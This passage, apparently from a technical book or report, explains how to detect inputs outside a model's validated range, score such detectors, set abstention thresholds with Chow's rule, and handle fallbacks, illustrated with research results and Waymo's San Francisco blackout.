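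A high score means the picture is far from every class. The method depends on features the network learned for telling its own classes apart, so if an orchid happens to share a poppy's features, the detector gives it a poppy's score.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

The score can also be the disagreement among an ensemble's models, usually measured as the standard deviation of their predictions. It gives no warning when the models agree on a wrong answer.

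*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that disagreement between models also reflects uncertainty about which model fits the familiar data best, so it shrinks as those data accumulate, however many foreign inputs remain. The researchers tested this with a related method that represents uncertainty about the weights of a network's last layer. As they added training data on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, the method got worse at detecting foreign pictures and its performance approached that of a single model.

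Ensembles still did best in a comparison of measures for models that predict a number. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, wanted a check on a model that predicts vaccine yields at the drug company GSK. They tested the measures on five public datasets with seven types of model. For each measure, they sorted the test cases from least to most suspicious and accepted them in that order until the average error reached a fixed limit. The table shows the percentage of cases accepted, which is a form of coverage.

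| Measure | Californian house prices | Boston house prices | Energy use of buildings | Abalone | Wine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 48 | 68 | 75 | 67 | 53 | 62 |
| Leverage | 68 | 60 | 27 | 58 | 27 | 48 |
| Distance to the fifth neighbour | 36 | 72 | 30 | 54 | 40 | 46 |
| Gaussian process variance | 9 | 70 | 10 | 64 | 28 | 36 |

The paper's text gives slightly different averages, but the ensemble also has the highest average there. No measure was best on every dataset. A Bayesian neural network, which treats its weights as uncertain and gives a spread of answers, averaged 45% when it was used to assess other models' predictions and 68% when it was used to assess its own. Part of this gain may come from better predictions, since Khurshid and colleagues note that a more accurate model accepts more cases under the same limit.

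The comparison used test cases drawn at random from the same data as the training cases, so it shows which measures pick out likely errors among familiar cases. A different measure might do best on shifted data.

### How researchers score a detector

Researchers can use AUROC to measure how well a detector separates foreign inputs from familiar ones, just as they use it to measure how well a sepsis model separates ill patients from well ones. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but it doesn't show how well the detector works at the threshold someone will use.

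A second common measure is the false alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags by mistake, when the threshold is set to catch 95% of foreign inputs. Many papers instead set the threshold to let 95% of familiar inputs pass and report the miss rate, the share of foreign inputs that also pass. Both versions are called FPR@95, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. A detector that guesses at random scores 95% on either.

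A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at a given threshold. Suppose the scores of familiar and foreign inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the AUROC is 0.90. To catch 95% of the foreign inputs, the detector must also flag 43% of the familiar ones. If it is allowed to flag only 1% of the familiar inputs, it catches 30% of the foreign ones.

Measured results can be worse. *TERMon* (2026), which describes a hardware monitor for small devices, tested a Mahalanobis detector on eight statistics from a CIFAR-10 network. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught only 4.9% of house-number photographs. The paper's own monitor, which checks ranges of values, caught 13.6%. Some ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures are so hard for the network that they produce statistics much like those from house numbers. *TERMon* does not claim to detect single foreign inputs reliably.

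Li and colleagues tested detectors based on class scores, including softmax confidence, on 14 larger networks trained on ImageNet. When the detectors accepted 95% of familiar pictures, they also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

### Foreign inputs and wrong answers

According to Li and colleagues, common detectors fail because they don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Detectors based on confidence measure how uncertain the network is about which of its own labels applies, and those based on feature distance measure how unusual the input's features are.

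Scores based on confidence or distance can misclassify familiar inputs as foreign and foreign inputs as familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network can reasonably have low confidence in any single label even though the photographs are familiar. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about a set of striped textures as about familiar pictures. When Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the network had learned nothing that separated dogs from cats.

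To estimate how much of this error a better score could remove, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of familiar and foreign pictures, which gave it information no real detector has. The classifier still couldn't fully separate difficult foreign pictures from familiar ones. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method using the same features. That goes slightly too far, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate pictures that a linear one cannot.

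Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of out-of-range inputs made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what kind of out-of-range inputs the model will receive.

Models that estimate how probable each input is under the familiar distribution also have these problems, as a simple example from Li and colleagues shows. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same probability, although 2 is much more likely to be foreign, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, gets 0.92 because it treats higher inputs as more likely to be foreign. Separating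 the two groups well depends on how probable an input is among foreign cases relative to familiar ones, and the familiar data can only be used to estimate the second probability.

People who rely on a prediction often care more about whether it is wrong than about where the input came from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, therefore distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from inputs on which the model isn't acceptably accurate. Drawing on work by Guerin and colleagues, it describes out-of-distribution detection as a rough proxy for error at best. For example, the estate agent's formula had an error of only 5% on flats of 120 to 150 square metres, even though they were unfamiliar.

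A detector can be good at finding foreign inputs and bad at finding errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, built a detector called CANARY to predict errors and compared it with 19 others. It takes a picture's features and works in four steps:

1. It removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training pictures vary most. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 dimensions.
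2. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest training picture of the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, by comparing each with its values on correctly classified validation pictures.
4. It adds the logarithms of the two percentiles, giving the softmax percentile a weight between 0.70 and 0.95, depending on the network.

The distance makes only a small correction. Suppose the weight on softmax is 0.9, and a picture is at the 30th percentile for confidence but only the 2nd for typicality. CANARY ranks it about the same as a picture at the 21st percentile for confidence with average typicality.

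The table shows how well four of the methods separated wrong predictions from right ones, measured by average AUROC across 77 kinds of altered or unusual pictures.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Nearest neighbours in the features | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
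| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

On ViT-B/16, the two plain distance methods did no better than chance at finding errors. CANARY improved on softmax confidence by less than 0.01 on all three networks. Its main advantage is consistency. Across 385 combinations of five networks and various picture types, its AUROC fell below that of softmax in only six, and never by more than 0.0002.

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an error when the picture looks typical of the wrong class. Any error detector is also a predictive model, so someone has to measure its accuracy too. It can supplement an out-of-range signal but can't replace it, because a low predicted risk of error on a new kind of input may also be an extrapolation.

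### When a network discards the evidence

Sometimes a network's features no longer contain the information that would mark an input as foreign. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) examines networks trained on a single kind of picture, such as medical images. If every training picture is an X-ray, the fact that a picture is an X-ray doesn't help distinguish one disease from another, so training doesn't push the network to keep that information.

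Their theorem makes this precise for an ideal learner, which keeps as little information about its input as it can while still predicting the label. It minimises I(x; z) − β·I(z; y), where x is the input, z its features and y the label. I(a; b) is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and β sets the weight given to accurate prediction. Suppose x consists of two independent parts: x_d, which shows what kind of picture it is, and x_y, which determines the label within that kind. Any information about x_d in the features increases I(x; z) without increasing I(z; y). So at the minimum I(x_d; z) = 0, and a detector that uses only z cannot tell what kind of picture the input is.

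Real networks don't compress their inputs this thoroughly. Networks trained on medical images let through 53% of handwritten digits when they let through 95% of familiar images. That is a poor result, because digits look nothing like medical images. But if the networks had lost all the information that distinguishes the two, they would have let through 95% of the digits. The experiments therefore support partial collapse, for which Yang and colleagues give a weaker mathematical bound.

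A different network can recover the information because it is still in the picture. The table compares a network given further training on one kind of picture with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained on many kinds and given no such further training. The figures show the share of unfamiliar pictures that each network fails to flag when 95% of familiar ones are accepted.

| Detector | Other kinds of picture | New classes of the same kind |
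|---|---|---|
| Network trained further on one kind | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Nearest neighbours in DINOv2's features | 0.9% | 79.7% |

Yang and colleagues combine the two kinds of features. A nearest-neighbour check on the general features first rejects pictures of another kind, using a threshold that accepts 99% of the training pictures. A detector that uses the specialised network's features then checks the rest. In the plant app, the first stage would easily reject a bicycle. An orchid could be missed, because it is a new class of the same kind of picture, and neither network detected such cases well.

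### What no detector can learn

Developers build a detector from familiar cases and want it to recognise unfamiliar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, identifies when this is possible. The paper defines detection as learnable if one procedure, given more and more familiar cases, approaches the lowest error that any available rule could achieve, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

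If the distributions of training inputs and foreign inputs may overlap, no procedure can, in general, build the best detector from the training records alone. If the foreign inputs to the agent's formula are all villas, the best detector accepts flats of 110 square metres. If they are instead flats of about 110 square metres from another city, identical to local ones in the recorded variables and much more numerous, the best detector rejects flats of this size. The agent's training records are the same in both cases, so any procedure builds the same detector from them, and that detector is wrong in at least one case.

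Even if familiar and foreign inputs never overlap, software can't always learn to tell them apart. Any finite set of known cases leaves gaps, and the records don't show whether new inputs in a gap will be familiar or foreign. Fang and colleagues proved this for some sets of detectors. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to all possible detectors, even with no fixed limit on how much data the learner may need.

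They also found conditions under which detection is learnable. Suppose every foreign input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The learner can then use a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts every input within τ of a training case. This detector never accepts a foreign input, and the share of familiar inputs it rejects shrinks towards zero as the training data accumulate. Detection is also learnable if the familiar and foreign distributions don't overlap and either the familiar or the foreign ones have sufficiently smooth densities.

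Training data can't confirm that such a gap exists, because the gap's size depends on the foreign inputs. A developer has to assume it from knowledge of the application. The assumption is reasonable for photos of bicycles sent to a plant app but doubtful for photos of a garden hybrid of two European species. Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones, but concluded that a universal detector shouldn't be expected. In their theorems, detection is learnable only if it succeeds against every foreign distribution under consideration, so a detector that falls short of this standard can still work well on the shifts that actually occur.

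### Monitors that use only predictions

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) proved that two models can have the same accuracy, calibration and interval hit rate in testing but behave very differently once in use.

The proof uses an input variable that is always zero in the test data. Suppose the agent's records have a column for swimming pools, but none of her 500 flats has a pool. One version of her formula gives pools no weight, while another subtracts 500,000 euros for a pool. Both give the same price for every flat in the records, so no test on those flats can tell them apart. For a villa with a pool, their prices differ by 500,000 euros.

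Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that an examiner needs access to the model's internal structure as well as its predictions to detect this kind of failure, assuming that all the evidence comes from the test distribution, before deployment. They state that the theorem does not cover monitors that have access to inputs during use. In their experiments, a monitor that used only unlabelled inputs to decide which cases to withhold cut the error by 28%. A box check would catch the villa at once, because the villa has a 1 in the pool column where every known case has a 0.

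Access to the structure isn't enough by itself, because an examiner who finds a weight of minus 500,000 euros still has to know that it is wrong. The proof therefore compares each model with a trusted reference profile, which someone has to supply. The theorem is a good argument against certifying a model from its test results alone, especially when its supplier allows no inspection, but it doesn't show that a detector working on live inputs must fail.

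### Changes that only outcomes reveal

These methods cannot detect that the metro station has closed, because softmax confidence, feature distance and ensemble disagreement depend only on the input after training. If the mix of flats stays the same, the AUROC for distinguishing cases before the closure from cases after it is exactly 0.5.

A few outcomes may be enough to reveal a large change. Suppose the formula's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 5% of the sale price. If buyers now pay a fifth less, the formula's prices are 25% too high on average, and the agent can detect this from two or three sales. For a shift of 2%, the agent needs about 50 sales for an 80% chance of detecting it with an ordinary statistical test.

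Outcomes can also be missing for some kinds of cases. A bank that rejects an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid, so it can't tell from its records whether the model has become wrong about people like her. The bank could find out by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject, though some of those loans would go bad.

Sometimes a developer can make a change of this kind show up in the inputs. If the agent's formula included the distance to the nearest working metro station, the closure would change that value for every flat nearby, and a detector could compare the new values with the known cases. But she would have to think of this variable before the station closed.

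### Testing a detector on unfamiliar shifts

A detector can do well on the foreign inputs its developers had in mind and fail on others. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and gave it an extra class for foreign objects, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice. Tests using only containers would have missed this failure.

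A fair test therefore uses whole kinds of shift that were kept out of development. The agent could remove all top-floor flats from her records, fit both the formula and the detector to the rest, and see how the detector scores the missing flats. Sanad and colleagues did the same for their processor model, leaving out one program at a time. Because the outcomes of the removed cases are known, the test also shows whether the formula's errors on them were large enough to deserve a warning. The agent has to choose her variables, settings and threshold before she looks at the results. If she changes the detector afterwards, she needs a new group of flats to test it again.

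Shin and Kim came close to this standard. They chose CANARY's weight using only familiar pictures, but they justified comparing each picture with its predicted class partly with results from ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs. They kept ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions, for a final test. CANARY again helped most where softmax confidence was weakest. Its AUROC was about one percentage point higher than softmax's for one version of ViT-B/16 and about the same for another.

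The test should include harmless changes as well as dangerous ones. If a plant app still names flowers correctly in slightly blurred photographs, it shouldn't flag every blurred photograph. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their collections of new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar classes. A test limited to new classes would not have revealed that loss.

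Developers should report the result for each kind of shift, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. The number of kinds tested matters more than the number of pictures. If a detector catches all ten held-out kinds, and these are a random sample of the kinds that will occur in use, it could still miss up to 26% of all kinds, at the 95% confidence level. Adding thousands of pictures of the same ten kinds doesn't lower that figure. In practice the sample isn't random, because developers can only hold out the kinds of shift for which they have data.

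## When to flag, abstain or hand over

A detector produces a score, but someone still has to choose the threshold for acting on it and what action to take. Those choices depend on how serious a mistake would be, how much time and money a second opinion would take, and how many cases the fallback can handle at once.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for abstaining in papers of 1957 and 1970, the first of them about machines that recognise printed characters. Suppose a wrong answer costs e, a review by a person costs r, and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p) · e on average. Giving the answer is therefore cheaper than a review when

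(1 − p) · e < r, or p > 1 − r/e

If a review carries a loss of 1 and an error a loss of 10, the model should hand over any case where its probability of being correct is below 1 − 1/10, or 90%. At exactly 90%, the expected loss from an error is 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as the loss from a review.

The rule depends only on whether a prediction's probability of being correct is above the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a review is treated as one fifth as bad as an error. This sets the threshold at 80%, so the prediction is accepted whether its true probability of being correct is 88% or 96%.

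The bar can also vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) generalizes the rule so that the cost of abstaining can depend on the input. If a radiologist costs three times as much at night, a hospital with these figures would set the bar at 90% by day and 70% by night. A reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time adds 0.5 to the cost of each review, which lowers the daytime bar from 90% to 85%.

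### Why the rule needs a separate range check

All of this assumes that p is the true probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that p cannot be known exactly in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues showed Chow's rule does poorly when estimates of p are far off. These estimates can be very far off when a model is used outside its validated range.

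The plant app gave 95% confidence with each of its 1,000 answers, but it was wrong on 45 of the 900 European plants and 40 of the 100 tropical ones. The bar is 90%, so Chow's rule lets every answer through. The total cost for each policy is:

| Policy | Cost of mistakes | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything, as Chow's rule advises | 850 | 0 | 850 |
| Review everything | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
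| Review only the tropical plants | 450 | 100 | 550 |

Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help. At 96% the app would stop answering altogether, because its confidence is the same for a daisy and an orchid. Only a check based on something other than confidence can reach the third row.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons for a model to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't reliably separate the right answer from the others, for instance because two classes overlap. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training examples. Most classifiers learn how labels depend on inputs but not which inputs are common, so their confidence can support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection.

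The survey describes a range check that filters cases before they reach the model. Developers can add it to any existing model, and the reason it stops a case is clear. However, it does not account for where the model tends to make mistakes. A sensible system therefore runs the range check first and then applies Chow's rule to the cases that pass, because the model's confidence figures have been tested only on cases within the range.

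### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs lie outside the model's validated range. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That gives 90 true flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the flags are correct.

The detector is quite good. If its scores followed two equal bell curves, its AUROC would be 0.98. As with the sepsis warnings, most flags are false because the cases they should catch are rare. A flag multiplies the odds that an input is foreign by 90/5, or 18, whatever those odds were to begin with:

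| Share of inputs outside the range | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

When 1% of inputs are foreign, catching all of them instead of 90% would raise the share of flags that are right only from 15% to 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% while still catching 90% of foreign inputs would raise it to 48%. But one threshold controls both rates, so cutting false alarms also means missing more foreign inputs. If the detector's scores for familiar and foreign inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the stricter threshold would catch 73% of foreign inputs, and 42% of its flags would be right.

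Whether 15% is too low depends on the costs. If q is the chance that a flagged photograph shows a tropical plant, the app's answer is right with probability 0.95 − 0.35q. This drops below the 90% bar once q passes one in seven, about 14%. So at 15% the flags are just worth reviewing: 585 reviews cost 585, and the unreviewed answers would contain about 61 mistakes, at a cost of 608. If only one input in 1,000 is foreign, reviewing the flags costs 509 and prevents mistakes worth 286. (This assumes that the wrongly flagged European plants are no harder than the others. They probably are somewhat harder, which makes review more worthwhile.)

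A developer who doesn't know the 60% figure can still calculate how poorly the model would have to perform outside its validated range for review to be worthwhile, then judge whether performance that poor is plausible.

### Reading the curve of error against coverage

Moving a confidence threshold trades mistakes for coverage, and developers usually show the trade as a curve. They sort the test cases from most to least confident, accept more and more of them, and plot the error rate among the accepted cases against the share accepted. Here are four points on such a curve for an invented model and 1,000 test cases, with the same costs as before:

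| Coverage | Mistakes among accepted cases | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 80% | 80 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 60% | 24 | 4% | 640 |
| 40% | 12 | 3% | 720 |

The right-hand end of the curve is the model's ordinary error rate, 20%. The curve would be flat at that rate if confidence carried no information. If every right answer ranked above every wrong one, the curve would stay at zero up to 80% coverage and then rise. A user who can tolerate a 4% error rate, for example, can read off the corresponding coverage.

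A user who knows her costs should check the error rate among the cases that lower coverage would send to review. Going from 60% to 40% coverage removes 200 cases with 12 mistakes, an error rate of 6%. Review is worthwhile only above 10%, so she should stop at 60%, even though going further would still lower the error rate on the remaining cases.

Papers often condense the curve to the area under it, with smaller areas better. Shin and Kim warn that this area mixes a model's accuracy with its ability to rank its own mistakes, because a more accurate model gets a smaller area however badly it ranks them. With perfect ranking, a model that is wrong 20% of the time has an area of 0.021, and one that is wrong 10% of the time has an area of 0.005. Shin and Kim subtract this best possible area and report the excess. The correction is incomplete, because a model with useless confidence scores has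 an excess of 0.18 at an error rate of 20% and 0.09 at 10%, so comparisons between models of very different accuracy still need care. They also measure the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong (2.4% at the third point above), which a model cannot improve by abstaining on easy cases.

None of these figures covers kinds of input that are missing from the test data. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that the test data must include inputs that call for the kind of rejection the user cares about.

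### When abstaining widens the gap between groups

The curve is also an average over everyone in the test. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) plots a separate curve for each group in five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. In each dataset, models tend to rely on a shortcut that usually works. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and then miss the fluid in patients without a tube. These patients most need the diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet.

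The researchers trained standard networks for average accuracy and formed groups from each combination of the correct label and the shortcut feature. The networks never saw the group. As the confidence threshold rose, average accuracy improved in all five datasets, but the worst group often missed out:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict hair colour and the shortcut was gender, the worst group's accuracy fell.
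- On the X-rays, on photographs of birds and on online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On pairs of sentences, where the task was to judge whether one follows from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% when average coverage dropped to half. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose the margins of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The first is centred on 1, which makes the model right 84% of the time, and the second on −0.25, which makes it right 40% of the time. If the model abstains whenever the margin lies between −1 and 1 (a confidence below about 88%), its accuracy rises to 96% on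 the first group and falls to 32% on the second. They also prove that, for a common class of symmetric margin distributions that includes the bell curve, a stricter threshold raises accuracy if the model starts above 50% and lowers it if the model starts below.

A group can also fall behind the others without its own accuracy dropping. The researchers compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread them over the groups at random. The real models did clearly worse on the worst group than the hypothetical ones.

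One remedy is to train the model with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group rather than the average loss. With this training, accuracy for the worst group improved in every dataset tested as coverage fell, at about the same rate as in the random comparison, though small gaps remained in the bird and X-ray datasets. Group DRO needs group labels during training, which developers often lack. Setting a separate threshold for each group is a weaker fix. It can give the groups equal coverage, but it can't help where the model's most confident answers are the ones most likely to be wrong.

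### What each fallback requires

Chow's rule treats review as something one can buy at a known price. In practice each fallback has conditions of its own.

| Fallback | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A person | Knowledge or evidence that the model lacks, time to use it, and enough staff for the busiest hour |
| A simpler model | Tests of that model that cover the case |
| A wider interval | Outcomes from similar cases, to determine how much wider |
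| A safe stop | A state that does no harm and can last until help comes |
| A new measurement | Time, equipment and a reason to doubt the first reading |

Handing a case to a person works only if it falls within that person's expertise. A botanist who knows only European plants may do no better than a plant-identification app on a tropical orchid. Switching to a simpler model can also fail, since simple models can be used outside their validated range too, as Crater, a one-line formula, was. A weather service might switch to a physics-based forecast when its AI model's forecast approaches a local record. Some evidence supports this, but it would also lead to more false alarms.

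Widening the interval still gives users a number, which suits those who must plan for something. However, nobody can determine the right width without relevant outcomes, which is why the reweighted conformal method's intervals became infinitely wide. Repeating the measurement is an easy way to settle the matter when the input is wrong, as a sodium value of 83 may be. It doesn't help when the input is correct, as when the 400-square-metre flat is really a villa.

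### When many systems ask for help at once

A safe stop is the natural fallback for a vehicle, but a power cut in San Francisco showed its limits for Waymo's driverless taxis. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. It also describes a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog that added to the congestion. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in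 smaller outages.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that signals began to fail around noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for some hours. Requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

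Local accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both mention more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were there. Still, according to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one spent 53 minutes on hold.

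A hypothetical fleet of 800 cars shows how such a queue forms. Normally each car asks for help once in two hours of driving, which makes about seven requests a minute, and ten operators can each answer one a minute. When the lights fail, each car asks every 20 minutes, and requests rise to 40 a minute. A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue stops growing when 600 cars are standing still and the other 200 produce ten requests a minute. Each new request then waits an hour. Doubling the staff leaves 400 cars waiting 20 minutes each. To clear the queue, the company needs either 40 operators or cars that ask a quarter as often.

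The calculation for a single car leaves out what happens when many cars need review at once. Chow's rule weighs one error against one review, but the burden of a review is stable only while requests are independent, so that when one car needs help, most others don't. In a power cut they all need it together, and each car added to the queue lengthens the wait. Stopping also does more harm when many cars do it. According to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and clearing them is hard for a system that treats each vehicle as independent.

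Dark traffic signals were arguably within each car's validated range, but nobody had shown that the fleet and its operators could together handle that load. A fallback also has a validated range, limited in part by the number of simultaneous requests.

Waymo's main changes reduce the number of requests its cars send to human operators. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dead signals triggers an internal alert. Reducing requests is probably more effective than hiring more operators, as the invented fleet suggests, but it also removes a check, and it is safe only if operators had seldom been overruling the cars. KQED reports that at a hearing in March 2026 the company said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, but gave no figure for extra staff in a surge. A state law requires that, by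 1 July 2026, emergency services be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

According to the filing, the event raises no safety issue for the regulator's current rulemaking. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake. His point is hard to dismiss because an earthquake would produce the same surge of requests, along with damaged roads and possibly a damaged phone network.

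### Watching the whole stream

Waymo's new alert responds to the number of requests, not to any single request. Counting flags can likewise make a detector useful even when most of its individual flags are false. In the example with 10,000 inputs, about 58 in every 1,000 raise a flag when 1% are foreign. If the foreign share rises to 10%, the count rises to 135 per 1,000. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 15, so the change is obvious.

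Statisticians have many tests for whether two batches of inputs come from the same source. One of the simplest is to train a classifier to tell recent inputs from old ones, then try it on inputs left out of its training. If it does better than guessing, the population has shifted. But such tests react to any difference, harmful or not. Given 20,000 inputs, an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting that an average has moved by a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which may not affect the predictions.

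Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to detect only the shifts that make a model worse, without knowing any outcomes. Their method, D3M, works in three steps:

1. They train a network whose last layer holds a range of plausible values instead of one fixed set, so that it can generate many slightly different models.
2. They draw a batch of familiar inputs, let the alternative models predict them, and record the highest rate at which any alternative disagrees with the main model. They repeat this many times to learn what is normal.
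3. In use, they compute the same figure for a batch of new inputs and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the normal values.

As with an ensemble, the alarm depends on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. The researchers tested D3M on heart patients from different hospitals, on a newer set of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, and on tissue slides from different hospitals. The shift was harmful in all three, so a higher percentage of alarms is better:

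| Method | Heart, 10 inputs | Heart, 50 | Photographs, 10 | Photographs, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Ensemble | 13% | 64% | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Classifier that tells old from new | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |

The classifier test did best on 50 heart patients and was useless on the new photographs, which look almost the same as the old ones even though networks make more mistakes on them. D3M was no more accurate than Detectron overall, but while the model is in use, it needs neither the training data nor any retraining. This helps because a hospital may not be allowed to keep the data. D3M was also erratic on 50 heart patients, where its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

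The researchers trained a model on general internal medicine records to predict death within 14 days, then tracked its performance over later half-years. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients of other ages, performance dropped. D3M detected the drop, but so did every other method they tried.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M catches harmful shifts only under certain assumptions about the change. Those assumptions have to exclude changes that don't show in the inputs, such as the metro station closing. A monitor that tests one batch a week at the 10% level will also raise about five false alarms a year.

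### Withdrawing and revalidating a model

An alarm about the data stream is a reason to collect outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues list responses including retraining, a deeper audit and a shadow run, in which the model makes predictions that nobody acts on. They suggest that a hospital committee review the alarms regularly. It would help to settle beforehand at what error rate the model will be withdrawn and who will make that decision, because people under pressure to keep a service running will find reasons to discount a warning, as the Columbia engineers and managers did.

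Developers can easily underestimate how many outcomes they need. Suppose the plant app must be wrong less than 10% of the time. If it names 29 new plants in a row correctly, its developers can rule out an error rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. But an app with a true error rate of 5% would get all 29 right less than a quarter of the time, so this test would usually fail a good model. A larger sample allows for some mistakes. With 10 errors in 200 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is a little over 8% at the same confidence level. The 200 cases have to come from the new population, so if only tropical plants are in doubt, they should all be tropical.

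After retraining the app, the developers have to repeat the test, because the earlier results apply only to the old version. They also have to update the detector's reference set, or it will keep flagging plants that the app has now passed a test on.

A model can often be withdrawn for only some of its inputs. The app could go on naming European plants while botanists identify the tropical ones. A full withdrawal sends every case to the fallback at once. In the example with 10,000 inputs, reviewers who had been handling 585 flagged cases would have to review all 10,000, about 17 times as many. An organisation that has no plan for that load will find it very hard to switch the model off, even when monitoring shows that it should.

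## Making the signal visible to those who rely on it

A good detector with a well-staffed fallback achieves nothing if the flag doesn't reach the person or program acting on the prediction. In two well-documented cases, one from aviation and one from satellite research, a range check worked as designed, but people still had trouble learning from it.

### When silence has two meanings

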